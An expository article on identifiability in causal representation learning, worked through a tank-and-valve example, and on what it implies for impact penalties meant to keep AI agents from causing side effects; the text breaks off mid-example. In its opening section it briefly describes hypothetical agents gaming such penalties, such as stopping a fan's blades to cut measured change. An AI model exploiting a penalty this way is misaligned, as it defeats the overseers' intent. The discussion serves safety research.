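# Identifiability of learned causal variables, and what it implies for measuring an AI agent's impact

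## Hidden causal variables and the problem of measuring change

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover hidden causal variables from raw recordings, for example the water level in a tank from camera images. Much of its theory concerns identifiability, or whether unlimited data would be enough to determine the hidden variables. Usually the data would determine them only partly, and the theorems describe which ambiguities remain.

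One proposal in AI safety is to make agents less destructive by subtracting an impact measure from their reward. The measure is a number for how much an agent's action changes the world relative to some baseline. Computing it requires choosing a description of the world in which to count the changes. If a learning algorithm supplies that description, any ambiguities it leaves unresolved can affect the penalty.

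*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the need for such a penalty with a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward covers only the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and it may be impossible to list everything the robot should leave alone. Penalising change in general looks easier. The simplest version penalises the agent for the distance between the present state and the initial state. This agent would resist every change, including those people make, so a better version compares the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, such as standing still.

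Amodei and colleagues then warned that these approaches may be "very sensitive to the representation of the state" and to the choice of distance. Their example was a spinning fan. If the state records the angle of the blades, it changes constantly, and an agent penalized for distance from the initial state could reduce its penalty by stopping the blades where they started. If the state records only the fan's speed, it stays the same while the fan runs steadily, and stopping the fan would increase the penalty.

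Later proposals have mostly taken the description of the world as given. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggested describing the world by millions or billions of "well-chosen variables", such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that with so many variables, the exact definition of each would not matter. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the field and concluded that a low-impact agent needs a baseline, a measure of difference and a world model, and that the choice of relevant features still depends on what people care about. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, defined side effects as the expected number of variables, other than the intended ones, that an agent's behaviour leaves changed. Their test environments are small grid worlds with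 predefined variables: the agent's position, whether it has picked up each tool, and whether it has trampled each plant.

A robot with a camera gets pixels instead, and counting changed pixels is a poor way to measure impact, since a cloud passing the window alters nearly all of them and a cracked vase in the corner alters very few. One appealing alternative is to learn the variables from the pixels. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a version of this, a side-effect penalty built on a neural network that compressed each observation into a single number. Some researchers would stop using world states altogether, as in the essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. If impact is measured as a distance between world states, that distance has to behave sensibly when the description of the world changes. The reference article *low impact* describes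 the most ambitious version of this goal, a distance that would work whether the agent models the world as atoms, quarks or chess moves.

### A tank, a valve and a camera

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) set out the field's programme. It observed that most work on causality assumes the causal variables are given, and proposed discovering them from low-level data as well.

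A small example will carry the definitions. A camera watches a tank that fills through a valve. Let V1 be the valve opening and V2 the water level, both in standardised units, so that zero means the average and a negative number means a valve more closed, or a level lower, than usual. The system obeys two equations:

V1 = U1, with U1 distributed N(0,1)

V2 = V1 + U2, with U2 distributed N(0,1)

N(0,1) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. U1 and U2 are independent noise terms that represent everything else that moves the valve or the water. V1 and V2 are *latent variables*, which means they help generate the data, but the camera doesn't record either one as a number.

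The pair of equations is a *structural causal model*, a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes, or *parents*, and independent noise. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives the *causal graph*, in this case V1 → V2. The basic theory allows no loops in the graph, so a float that shuts the valve as the water rises would need a more elaborate model. A variable's *mechanism* is its conditional distribution given its parents. The valve has no parents, so its mechanism is N(0,1). The level's mechanism is N(v,1) when the valve is at v. Multiplying the two mechanisms gives the joint distribution of valve and level.

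The *mixing function* f turns the latent variables into the image the camera records, X = f(V1, V2). Its inverse, the *unmixing function*, recovers the valve opening and the level from an image. A learning algorithm has neither function. It searches for its own unmixing function, and the list of numbers this function computes from an image is the *representation*. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) assumes that f is smooth with a smooth inverse, and that the algorithm is given the number of latent variables. The first assumption fails if the valve is hidden from the camera behind the tank, because different valve openings can then produce the same image.

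The model is causal because it describes the effects of interventions. A *perfect intervention* changes one variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its parents. For instance, a worker disconnects the valve and fills the tank from a hose to a randomly chosen level. A *soft intervention* also changes the mechanism but may leave the dependence in place, as when a worker half-blocks the pipe so that V2 = 0.5·V1 + U2. An *environment* is a dataset from the same system in which some mechanisms may have changed but the mixing function has not. A week of normal running and a week with the hose are two environments. If somebody moves the camera between the two weeks, the mixing function changes and the comparison is no longer valid.

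Observing a high level in the tank and causing one justify different predictions about the valve. In normal operation, when the level is observed at 2, the average valve opening is 1. If the worker raises the level to 2 with a hose, the average opening stays at 0. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point with storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe fairly well, although adding storks would not raise the birth rate. This difference is essential for an impact measure because the agent's actions are interventions.

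Many results also assume *faithfulness*, meaning that the only independences in the data are those the graph implies. The tank satisfies this assumption, because the graph has an arrow from valve to level and the two variables vary together. The assumption fails if we add an automatic drain V3 that opens along with the valve, so that V3 = V1 + U3 and V2 = V1 − V3 + U2. Substitution gives V2 = U2 − U3, so the level is statistically independent of the valve even though the valve still feeds the tank. Von Kügelgen and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that such exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the arrows are random. But engineers do not choose these strengths at random, and a controller that holds a level steady is designed to produce this cancellation.

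### The same pictures from different variables

Suppose a learner recovers the tank model perfectly but lists the level first, as W1, and the valve second, as W2. Its mixing function is then g(w1, w2) = f(w2, w1), which produces exactly the same images. The arrow now runs from W2 to W1, but it still represents the valve's effect on the level.

The same is true of units. Suppose the learner records the level in a unit a tenth the size, W2 = 10·V2, and the new mixing function divides by ten before producing the image, so that g(v1, w2) = f(v1, w2/10). The images stay the same, but the equation for the level becomes W2 = 10·V1 + 10·U2, and the valve's effect changes from 1 to 10. Measuring down from the lid instead of up from the floor gives W2 = −V2, and the effect becomes −1. The new scale can also be a curved function of the old one, as litres are of height in a tank that widens towards the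 top. In each case the mixing function undoes the recoding. Interventions don't reveal the change of scale either, because a worker who uses a hose to set the level to 1 in the original unit has also set it to 10 in the smaller one.

Unlike a reading from a gauge on the tank wall, a variable learned from pictures has no unit set by convention. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) see no reasonable way to decide even whether a model should code an object's horizontal position from left to right or from right to left.

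An *elementwise reparametrisation* rescales each variable separately with a smooth, invertible function, which may be nonlinear or reverse the variable's direction. Two representations are *CRL equivalent* (CRL stands for causal representation learning) if they and their causal graphs are the same up to reordering the variables and elementwise reparametrisation. All the recodings of the tank above are CRL equivalent to the original.

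A penalty on distance depends on the unit chosen for each variable. Suppose an agent's action can have two outcomes. In the first, the valve ends 2 units from its baseline and the water level ends where it would have been anyway. In the second, the valve ends at its baseline and the water level is off by 1 unit. The straight-line distances are 2 and 1, so the agent prefers to disturb the water level. If the level is measured in a unit one-tenth the size, the distances are 2 and 10, and the agent prefers to disturb the valve. Changing the unit does not change the camera image of either outcome or the fit to the data.

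The choice of units can also mislead a causal analysis when the variables are observed directly. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) reviews methods that infer the direction of causation by assuming that all noise terms have the same variance, and notes that rescaling a variable can break this assumption. The assumption holds in the tank example, where the valve has variance 1 and the level has variance 2, so such a method correctly identifies the variable with the smaller variance as the cause. If the level is divided by ten, its variance drops to 0.02, and the same method would wrongly identify the water level as the cause of the valve opening.

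### What it means to be identifiable

In statistics, a model's parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of the data. Nelson and colleagues trace one line of the idea's history in econometrics to Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl, who asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the distribution of the observed variables. Ni gives a version that allows for partial answers, in which the data identify a target, such as the graph or the size of an effect, if it has the same value in every model under consideration that produces the observed distribution. Among the recodings of the tank, the data identify the existence of an arrow from valve to level but not the size of the effect, which can be 1, 10 or −1.

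Because some recodings are always available, we cannot expect a learned representation to be fully identifiable. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) describes the usual fallback as identification up to an equivalence class. A representation is *identifiable up to a class of transformations* if any two models that fit the data perfectly differ only by a transformation in that class. A smaller class gives a stronger result. A theorem that allowed every invertible transformation would be useless, because the learned level could then be a mixture of the true level and the valve.

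This definition compares models with each other. It applies to the actual tank only if the process that generated the images is one of the candidate models. In that case the true model also fits perfectly, and every other perfect fit must match it up to the class. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) note in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that the field uses several definitions of identifiability. Those definitions differ on this point, among others. Nelson and colleagues call a representation statistically identifiable when repeated training yields the same one, and structurally identifiable when it matches the variables that generated the data. A straight line fitted to curved data is identifiable only in the statistical sense, because with enough data the fit returns the same slope every time, although no straight line produced the data. An impact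 measure that is identifiable only in this sense would give consistent penalties, but they might not correspond to anything in the tank.

Two models can make nearly the same predictions and still represent their inputs very differently. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a family of predictive models that includes image classifiers and GPT-style language models. These models compare a representation of the input with one vector for each possible label. If two of them make exactly the same predictions, and their vectors span the whole space, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when the predictions are only almost the same. They built pairs of models with shuffled label vectors and then made the vectors longer. Both models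 became nearly certain of the same labels, yet no linear map connected their representations. They also found markedly dissimilar representations in some similarly accurate classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Although their theorem does not cover image-generating models like the tank's, it is a reason for caution about any network whose fit is very good but not perfect.

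Identifiability is separate from accurate estimation. Ni distinguishes four questions: what the distribution identifies, how to estimate it, how to compute the estimate, and how uncertain the result is. An identifiable quantity may still be estimated poorly from a few hundred images, in which case more images help. But more images cannot determine the unit of the water level. Another year of footage would give a more precise estimate of how often each picture occurs, but height and litres would explain that footage equally well.

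## Why passive observation does not single out the variables

Each learned variable still corresponds to one true variable if the variables are reordered or their units are changed. A single dataset recorded while the tank runs normally does not guarantee this correspondence. Latent variables that each mix the valve opening with the water level fit the images equally well, no matter how many images the dataset contains.

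### Rotating independent factors

The oldest example comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains correlated measurements, such as scores on different school tests, by a few hidden factors. It assumes that the factors are independent and normally distributed (Gaussian), and that each measurement is a weighted sum of them plus noise. Take two factors S1 and S2, each distributed N(0,1), and rotate them by 45 degrees:

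R1 = (S1 + S2)/√2

R2 = (S2 − S1)/√2

Each new factor has variance ½(1 + 1) = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so R1 and R2 have exactly the same joint distribution as S1 and S2. If the mixing function turns them back by 45 degrees before computing the measurements, the data look the same. Any other angle works too, because a plot of many draws of S1 and S2 is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) adds that n measurements have only about n²/2 distinct variances and covariances, too few to determine the n² weights of a square mixing matrix.

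The problem disappears if the factors are not Gaussian. Suppose S1 and S2 are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their plot fills a square. The rotation turns the square into a diamond. R1 and R2 still have zero covariance, but they are no longer independent, because when R1 is at its maximum, R2 must be 0. An algorithm that requires the factors to be independent can therefore reject R1 and R2.

This is the idea behind linear independent component analysis (ICA), which can separate, for example, the voices in a crowded room using recordings from several microphones. If the recordings are weighted sums of independent sources, and at most one source is Gaussian, then unlimited data determine the sources up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the result through the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables are. The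 algorithm can therefore recover the sources by searching for the weighted sums of the recordings that are furthest from Gaussian.

### When the mixing is curved

As the water rises, a pixel changes abruptly from the colour of the wall to the colour of the water, so a camera image is not a weighted sum of the sources. If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, the sources' independence is not enough to identify them, even if they are far from Gaussian.

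The statistician Georges Darmois gave the basic construction in 1952. Take any two measurements X1 and X2, however strongly they are related. Let Y1 be the percentile rank of X1, the share of observations with a smaller value. Then let Y2 be the percentile rank of X2 among only those observations that have the same X1:

Y2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1)

Y2 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever the value of X1, so it is independent of Y1. Paediatricians' growth charts work this way. Older children are taller, but knowing a child's height percentile for her age does not help you guess how old she is.

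Together Y1 and Y2 determine X1 and X2, so they are a legitimate pair of independent latent variables. But Y1 is just the first measurement on another scale. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, since any measurement could count as an independent component. Knowing the true sources' distributions would not help, because we can change the scales of Y1 and Y2 to give them any distributions we like. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the construction produces independent components even if the true sources are dependent. Finding independent components is therefore no evidence that the true sources are independent.

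Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and how to construct families of them. One family, which Gresele and colleagues describe, brings back the rotation by converting each source to a standard Gaussian through its percentile rank, rotating the Gaussians, and converting them back. For example, two sources at their 84th and 50th percentiles become the Gaussian values 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.71 and −0.71, the 76th and 24th percentiles. The new sources have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, but each new source depends on both old ones.

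### Twelve thousand trained models

In the late 2010s many researchers hoped that neural networks would find the right variables anyway. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder network compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes the numbers towards a chosen distribution, the prior, which is usually a set of independent Gaussians. Several variants pushed harder towards independence. Researchers hoped that each number would then correspond to one feature of the scene, such as an object's position or colour. This property is called disentanglement.

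*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that independence alone cannot identify the latent variables. For any two or more independent latent variables, there are infinitely many invertible transformations that preserve their joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. So for any model that finds the true features, there is another that mixes them together and fits the data equally well. In practice, a particular network might still happen to favour the right solution on a particular kind of image.

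"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested six methods on seven sets of simple images, such as drawn shapes and cars. Each method ran at six strengths of its extra training term and with 50 random seeds, for more than 12,000 models in total. Each model was scored on six measures of disentanglement, using the true features. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41%.

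Choosing a good model without knowing the true features was also hard. Locatello and colleagues picked the best-scoring setting on one dataset and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and scoring measure stayed the same, but in only 54.9% when both changed. These networks are small by present standards, and larger ones might tend to learn better representations. The theorem applies to networks of any size, though. If an impact measure were built on such a representation, the penalty for breaking a vase could depend on the random seed used in training.

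### The noise terms explain the pictures too

Causal variables add a difficulty of their own. The methods above look for independent variables, and the valve and the water level are not independent. What is independent in the tank is the noise:

U1 = V1

U2 = V2 − V1

U2 is the amount by which the level exceeds what the valve opening predicts. A model with U1 and U2 as its latent variables and no arrows between them can produce the same images as the true model. Its mixing function is g(u1, u2) = f(u1, u1 + u2), which computes the level and then renders the image. von Kügelgen and colleagues call this model the "spurious ICA solution". Every structural causal model without loops has one, because substituting its equations into each other expresses all the variables in terms of the noise.

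A learner cannot count on finding even the noise terms. In the tank they are two independent standard Gaussians, so we can rotate them by 45 degrees:

R1 = (U1 + U2)/√2 = V2/√2

R2 = (U2 − U1)/√2 = (V2 − 2·V1)/√2

The water level, in a different unit, is now one of the independent variables, and the valve appears only as part of a mixture. We get the same pair, up to scale and direction, by applying Darmois's construction to the level first and the valve second.

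Even if the learner were told the values of V1 and V2, the direction of the arrow between them would still be undetermined. A reversed model, in which the level has distribution N(0,2) and the valve is half the level plus noise of variance ½, gives the same joint distribution as the true model. Only an extra assumption, such as equal noise variances, would rule out the reversed model.

The four models below generate exactly the same distribution of images. The last column gives the values each model assigns to an image with the valve at 1 and the level at 2.

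| Model | First variable | Second variable | Arrow | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | V1 | V2 | valve → level | 1, 2 |
| Independent noises | V1 | V2 − V1 | none | 1, 1 |
| Rotated noises | V2/√2 | (V2 − 2·V1)/√2 | none | 1.41, 0 |
| Reversed model | V1 | V2 | level → valve | 1, 2 |

The models predict different effects of actions. For instance, the reversed model wrongly predicts that filling the tank to 2 with a hose would raise the average valve opening to 1. A penalty that counts changed variables would also depend on the model. When an agent opens the valve by one unit, the level rises too, which counts as two changes in the true model but only one in the noise model.

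### Which ambiguities remain

*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) proves a theorem that covers all these cases. Building such a model requires choosing which mixing functions and latent distributions to allow. If two models with allowed mixing functions f and g both fit the data perfectly, we can translate the first model's latent variables into the second's by computing an image with f and then decoding it with the inverse of g. This translation also turns one allowed latent distribution into another.

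The theorem states that the remaining ambiguities are exactly the transformations with both properties:

remaining ambiguities = A(F) ∩ A(P)

A(F) is the set of transformations that the allowed mixing functions F make possible, A(P) is the set that the allowed latent distributions P make possible, and ∩ means that a transformation must belong to both. The theorem assumes that all allowed mixing functions are invertible and have the same set of possible outputs. It permits measurement noise as long as the noise does not make two different distributions identical.

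In factor analysis the mixing is linear, so A(F) contains only linear transformations. The latent distribution is always the standard Gaussian, so A(P) contains only transformations that preserve it. Rotations and reflections belong to both sets. Rescaling is linear but changes the variance from 1, so it is not in A(P). Linear ICA allows any independent non-Gaussian sources, so its A(P) includes rescaling but excludes rotation. With unrestricted nonlinear mixing, A(F) contains every smooth invertible transformation and excludes none of the mixtures described above.

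Allowing fewer mixing functions can reduce the ambiguity. Gresele and colleagues proposed that each source should affect the measurements in its own direction. For the tank, this means that if we take the pixel changes caused by a slight turn of the valve and multiply them, pixel by pixel, by those caused by a slight rise in the level, the products should add up to zero. They do if the valve and the water occupy separate parts of the picture. The noise model does not meet this condition because changing U1 moves both the valve and the water, so it affects the same pixels as U2. Gresele and colleagues developed their theory for independent sources, so it offers no guarantee for the tank, but the example shows how an assumption about the camera can help distinguish models when the images alone cannot.

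Stronger assumptions make it possible to recover some causal variables from a single dataset. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data* (Welch, Zhang and Uhler, 2024) assumes linear mixing, additive Gaussian noise, and effects that are curved functions of their causes. In a tank where the level V2 depends on the valve opening V1 through V2 = h(V1) + U2, with U2 as the noise, the logarithm of the joint density contains the term −½(v2 − h(v1))². Its second derivative with respect to the level is −1 everywhere, while its second derivative with respect to the valve opening varies because h is curved. This difference shows which variable is the effect and lets the method recover the valve opening up to scale.

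The level stays mixed with the valve. For any number c, the quantity V2 + c·V1 equals h(V1) + c·V1 + U2, which is also a curved function of the valve plus the same noise, so it fits just as well as V2. Welch and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, each variable can remain mixed with others at the same depth in the causal graph or further upstream. The noise terms are less mixed, and in this tank the method would recover both up to scale. But the result requires linear mixing, or a special kind of curved mixing that reduces to it, and a camera provides neither.

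### What a second environment adds

The other way to reduce the ambiguity is to collect data from more than one environment. Since the mixing function is the same in all of them, a single transformation has to turn allowed latent distributions into allowed ones in each. Xi and Bloem-Reddy's formula becomes

remaining ambiguities = A(F) ∩ A(P in environment 1) ∩ A(P in environment 2) ∩ …

Each new environment can remove transformations from this set but never add any. It may remove none, for instance if the second week at the tank was just like the first.

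Whether a second environment rules out the rotation depends on what changes between the environments. If the variance of S1 in the two-Gaussian example rises from 1 to 4, the covariance of R1 and R2 becomes ½(1 − 4) = −1.5. Requiring independence in both environments then rules out the rotated pair and, if the mixing is linear, determines the factors up to order and scale. If instead the average of S1 moves from 0 to 3 and both variances stay at 1, the averages of R1 and R2 become 2.1 and −2.1, but the two are still independent, so the same requirement does not rule out the rotation.

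Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) extended this approach to curved mixing in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. They first showed that no single fixed prior, with or without independent variables, makes a VAE identifiable. Their identifiable VAE uses a prior that varies with an additional observed quantity, such as a class label, a time segment or the number of the environment. For each value of this quantity, the latent variables must be independent, and each must follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. If n latent variables each have k distribution parameters that can change, the theorem requires nk + 1 sufficiently different environments, or five for two Gaussians whose means and variances both change. Under mild smoothness conditions, the data then determine the latent variables up to order and elementwise reparametrisation.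 They also proved that Gaussians with changing means and fixed variances remain mixed, for the same reason as in the example above.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. After matching each learned variable with the true one it resembled most, they found an average correlation above 95%, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement did not recover the variables well. The data were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the result shows that the method can recover the variables when those assumptions hold, but it is little evidence about real recordings. They later withdrew a claim that the theorem also covers discrete data, after finding an error in the proof. Strictly speaking, this excludes digital images, which record brightness in steps.

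A long passive recording may supply changes of this kind without experiments if conditions drift, for example between day and night. The order of the frames can also help. Darmois's construction treats each observation as an independent draw, but Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in a video, independent sources must also be independent of each other's past and future values. This adds many constraints, which are enough to identify the sources if there is enough dependence over time.

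All these results concern independent sources, which in the tank are the noise terms. Suppose that over five weeks the variances and averages of U1 and U2 change enough to satisfy the theorem. An identifiable VAE would then recover U1 and U2, each on its own scale. It would exclude the rotated noises, but its second variable would be the unexplained part of the water level, not the level itself. Recovering the noise terms is useful when the causal variables are observed directly. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a method that finds the direction of an arrow by checking which variable is independent of one of the recovered noise terms. A camera alone provides no list of valve openings and levels to compare with the recovered terms.

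Recovering the level requires a theorem that allows latent variables to affect one another. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves one for models with additive noise and curved mixing. Given suitable environments, a learner can recover the whole causal graph, though some variables can remain mixed with some of their parents. In the tank example, the learner would find the arrow from valve to level, but its second variable could still be a mixture of valve and level.

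## Recovery up to order and scale

Perfect interventions can separate the level from the valve. In normal operation, a learner that has found the valve could still take V2 + c·V1 as its second variable, for any number c. When a worker fills the tank from a hose to random levels, the valve and level become independent, and the covariance of V2 + c·V1 with the valve is c. If the learner is told that the worker ignored the valve, it must therefore set c = 0. Theorems published since 2022 extend this argument to curved mixing functions, larger graphs and learners that aren't told which variable the worker changed. The strongest show that the variables and the graph can be recovered up to CRL equivalence.

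### Why more experiments do not fix the scale

A learner's answer has two parts, an unmixing function h and a causal graph G. von Kügelgen and colleagues call two answers (h1, G1) and (h2, G2) equivalent if

h2 = P ∘ φ ∘ h1 and G2 = π(G1)

Here h1 computes a list of variables from an image, φ changes the scale of each variable separately, and P puts the list into a new order π. The same reordering must be applied to the graph. A model that swaps the variables but leaves the arrow where it was is not equivalent, because it makes the level a cause of the valve. If the graph has no arrows, the definition reduces to the usual one for independent sources.

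Von Kügelgen and colleagues then proved that interventions cannot shrink this class. For any intervention on the true variables and any equivalent representation, some intervention on only the corresponding learned variables produces exactly the same images. For example, if the learner's variable is W2 = −10·V2, a hose that sets the level to N(1,1) also sets W2 to N(−10,100). The same is true of soft interventions, so a half-blocked pipe, V2 = 0.5·V1 + U2, becomes W2 = −5·V1 − 10·U2.

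The proof uses the change-of-variables formula for densities. Each variable is rescaled separately, so each mechanism has its own stretching factor, and replacing one mechanism in the first representation replaces exactly one in the second. The noise model from passive observation lacks this property. Its second variable is U2 = V2 − V1, and when the hose sets the level to a random value H, this becomes H − V1, which depends on the first variable. A perfect intervention on the level would therefore have to add an arrow in the noise model, so a learner that assumes perfect interventions can reject that model. Fixing the scale requires other information, such as a few frames labelled with a gauge reading.

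### Two variables and three datasets

The basic theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues concerns two variables and three datasets. For the tank, the datasets are a week of normal running, a week in which an operator gives the valve a new distribution of openings, and a week with the hose. The normal week is labelled, but the other two have no labels showing which one changed the cause and which changed the effect. The mixing function and the mechanisms can have any smooth form, and every combination of valve opening and level must be possible in every week.

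Write Z1 and Z2 for the learned variables, with densities q, and keep p for the true densities. A tilde marks a mechanism that an intervention has replaced. Suppose for now that the learner has matched the weeks to the right variables. Its model and the true one must agree on how common every image is, which in the normal week gives

q(z1) · q(z2 | z1) = p(v1) · p(v2 | v1) · J

where J is the factor by which the translation from learned to true variables stretches volume. In the valve week only the valve's mechanism differs:

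q̃(z1) · q(z2 | z1) = p̃(v1) · p(v2 | v1) · J

Dividing the second equation by the first removes almost everything:

q̃(z1) / q(z1) = p̃(v1) / p(v1)

The left side doesn't contain z2, so varying z2 can't change the right side. If the ratio on the right always rises with v1, or always falls, then v1 can't change either. So the true valve opening depends only on the first learned variable.

This ratio is how many times as common an image is in the valve week as in the normal week. If the operator shifts the valve from N(0,1) to N(1,1), the ratio is exp(v1 − ½). Its logarithm plus ½ is the valve opening, so we could calculate the opening from the frequencies of the images if we knew the two distributions. If the operator changes only the variance, from N(0,1) to N(0,4), the ratio is ½·exp(3·v1²/8). This is the same for an opening of 1 and an opening of −1, so we couldn't recover the opening's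 sign. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the ratio to have a non-zero slope everywhere.

The hose week then fixes the second variable. After cancelling the factors that belong to the valve, we have

q̃(z2) = p̃(v2) · |∂v2/∂z2|

and this holds for every value of z1. In other words, whatever the valve is doing, the translation from z2 to v2 turns one fixed distribution into another fixed distribution. A lemma from Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, shows that a smooth function of one variable can do this in only two ways. It can match percentiles in the same order, so that the 10th goes to the 10th, or in reverse, so that the 10th goes to the 90th. A smooth translation can't jump from one to the other as z1 varies, so it must be the same for every z1, and v2 depends on z2 alone.

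This last step requires a perfect intervention. If the worker had only half-blocked the pipe, the level's distribution would still vary with the valve, both sides of the equation would contain z1, and a different translation could be valid at each valve opening. The arrow follows from faithfulness, because each learned variable now corresponds to one true variable, and so the learned pair is dependent exactly when the true pair is.

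### When the learner confuses cause and effect

The learner might instead have attributed the hose week to its cause and the valve week to its effect. Dividing the densities for the hose week by those for the normal week then gives

q̃(z1) / q(z1) = p̃(v2) / p(v2 | v1)

The right side, R, measures how much more common an image is in the hose week than in the normal week. According to the mistaken model, R depends only on Z1, and the valve week did not affect Z1. R should then have the same distribution over images from the valve week as over images from the normal week.

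The theorem's *genericity condition* is that the distribution of R differs between the two weeks. Formally, some continuous function of R must have a different average in each week. R itself won't work because its average is always 1, but in the tank its logarithm does. With the hose set to N(0,1), log R equals ½·v1² − v1·v2, which averages −0.5 over the normal week and −1 over the week in which the valve has distribution N(1,1). This difference rules out the mistaken model. If we swap the two interventions and repeat the comparison, the distributions agree because the hose has no effect on the valve, and this asymmetry identifies the valve as the cause.

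Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that the condition should hold for randomly chosen mechanisms and can fail only if the mechanisms are fine-tuned to one another. But symmetry is enough to cause such a failure. Suppose the hose stays at N(0,1) and, in the valve week, the openings' distances from their earlier average of zero have the same distribution as before, but more of the openings are on the open side. At a given valve opening, the distribution of log R depends only on the opening's distance from zero, so the overall distribution of log R is the same in both weeks and the condition fails. An experimenter could cause this by accident by centring a setting on its usual value.

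Strictly, the Gaussian tank also falls outside this theorem, which requires the ratio for the level to have a non-zero slope everywhere. When the valve is at 0, R equals 1 at every level, so the slope is zero. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues proved a theorem for linear Gaussian models that does cover the tank, in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023).

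### More than two variables

With n variables, there are n! − 1 ways to match the interventions to the wrong variables, which is 1 for two variables and 119 for five. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per variable is still enough under suitable genericity conditions, but their proof of the general case requires two distinct perfect interventions per variable. The learner must also know which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable, but not which variable that is.

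Pairs of weeks help because the parents cancel when one density is divided by the other. Suppose the hose sets the level to N(0,1) in one week and N(1,1) in another. Dividing the second density by the first leaves exp(v2 − ½), which doesn't depend on the valve, so the level depends on only one learned variable, by the same reasoning as before. Pairs also rule out mistaken matches. If two pairs of weeks both changed the level and the learner attributed one pair to Z1 and the other to Z2, the level would have to depend only on Z1 and also only on Z2. It would then be constant, which is impossible because the translation is invertible. The theorem doesn't require data from a week of normal running.

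The two interventions on a variable must differ over its whole range. If two settings of the valve agree over some range of openings, and two settings of the hose agree over some range of levels, then the learned variables can still mix valve opening and level within those ranges without changing any of the datasets.

Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2025), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, proved a version in which the learner doesn't have to know the pairs, provided it also has data from normal running. They also didn't assume faithfulness, which a controlled tank can violate when a drain cancels the valve's effect. Their proof uses the *score*, the list of slopes of the log-density along each variable. Between the two hose weeks, the log-density changes by v2 − ½, so the score changes by 0 in the valve's direction and 1 in the level's. Between normal running and a hose week,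 the score changes in both directions, because the level's old mechanism involved the valve. A learner can therefore search for the representation that makes the score changes between paired weeks as sparse as possible. Varıcı and colleagues also showed how to compute these changes from the scores of the images, so the learner doesn't need a new estimate for each candidate representation.

### What stronger assumptions buy

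One intervention per variable is enough if the learner knows more about the system. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) assumes that both the causal model and the mixing are linear. One perfect intervention on each variable, along with data from normal running, then determines the graph and the variables up to order and a linear scale. The method compares precision matrices, the inverses of covariance matrices. In normal running, the precision matrix of valve and level has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). If an operator reduces the valve's variance to ¼, the first entry becomes 5 and the others stay the same, so the change has rank one. If a hose sets the level to N(0,1), the matrix becomes the identity, and the change has rank two. Linear mixing preserves these ranks, so the learner can tell from the pixels which week's intervention changed a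 variable with no parents. The method can then work down the graph from that variable.

Squires and colleagues also proved that leaving out one variable can make the model unidentifiable. In their example Z2 causes Z1:

Z2 = E2 and Z1 = −Z2 + E1

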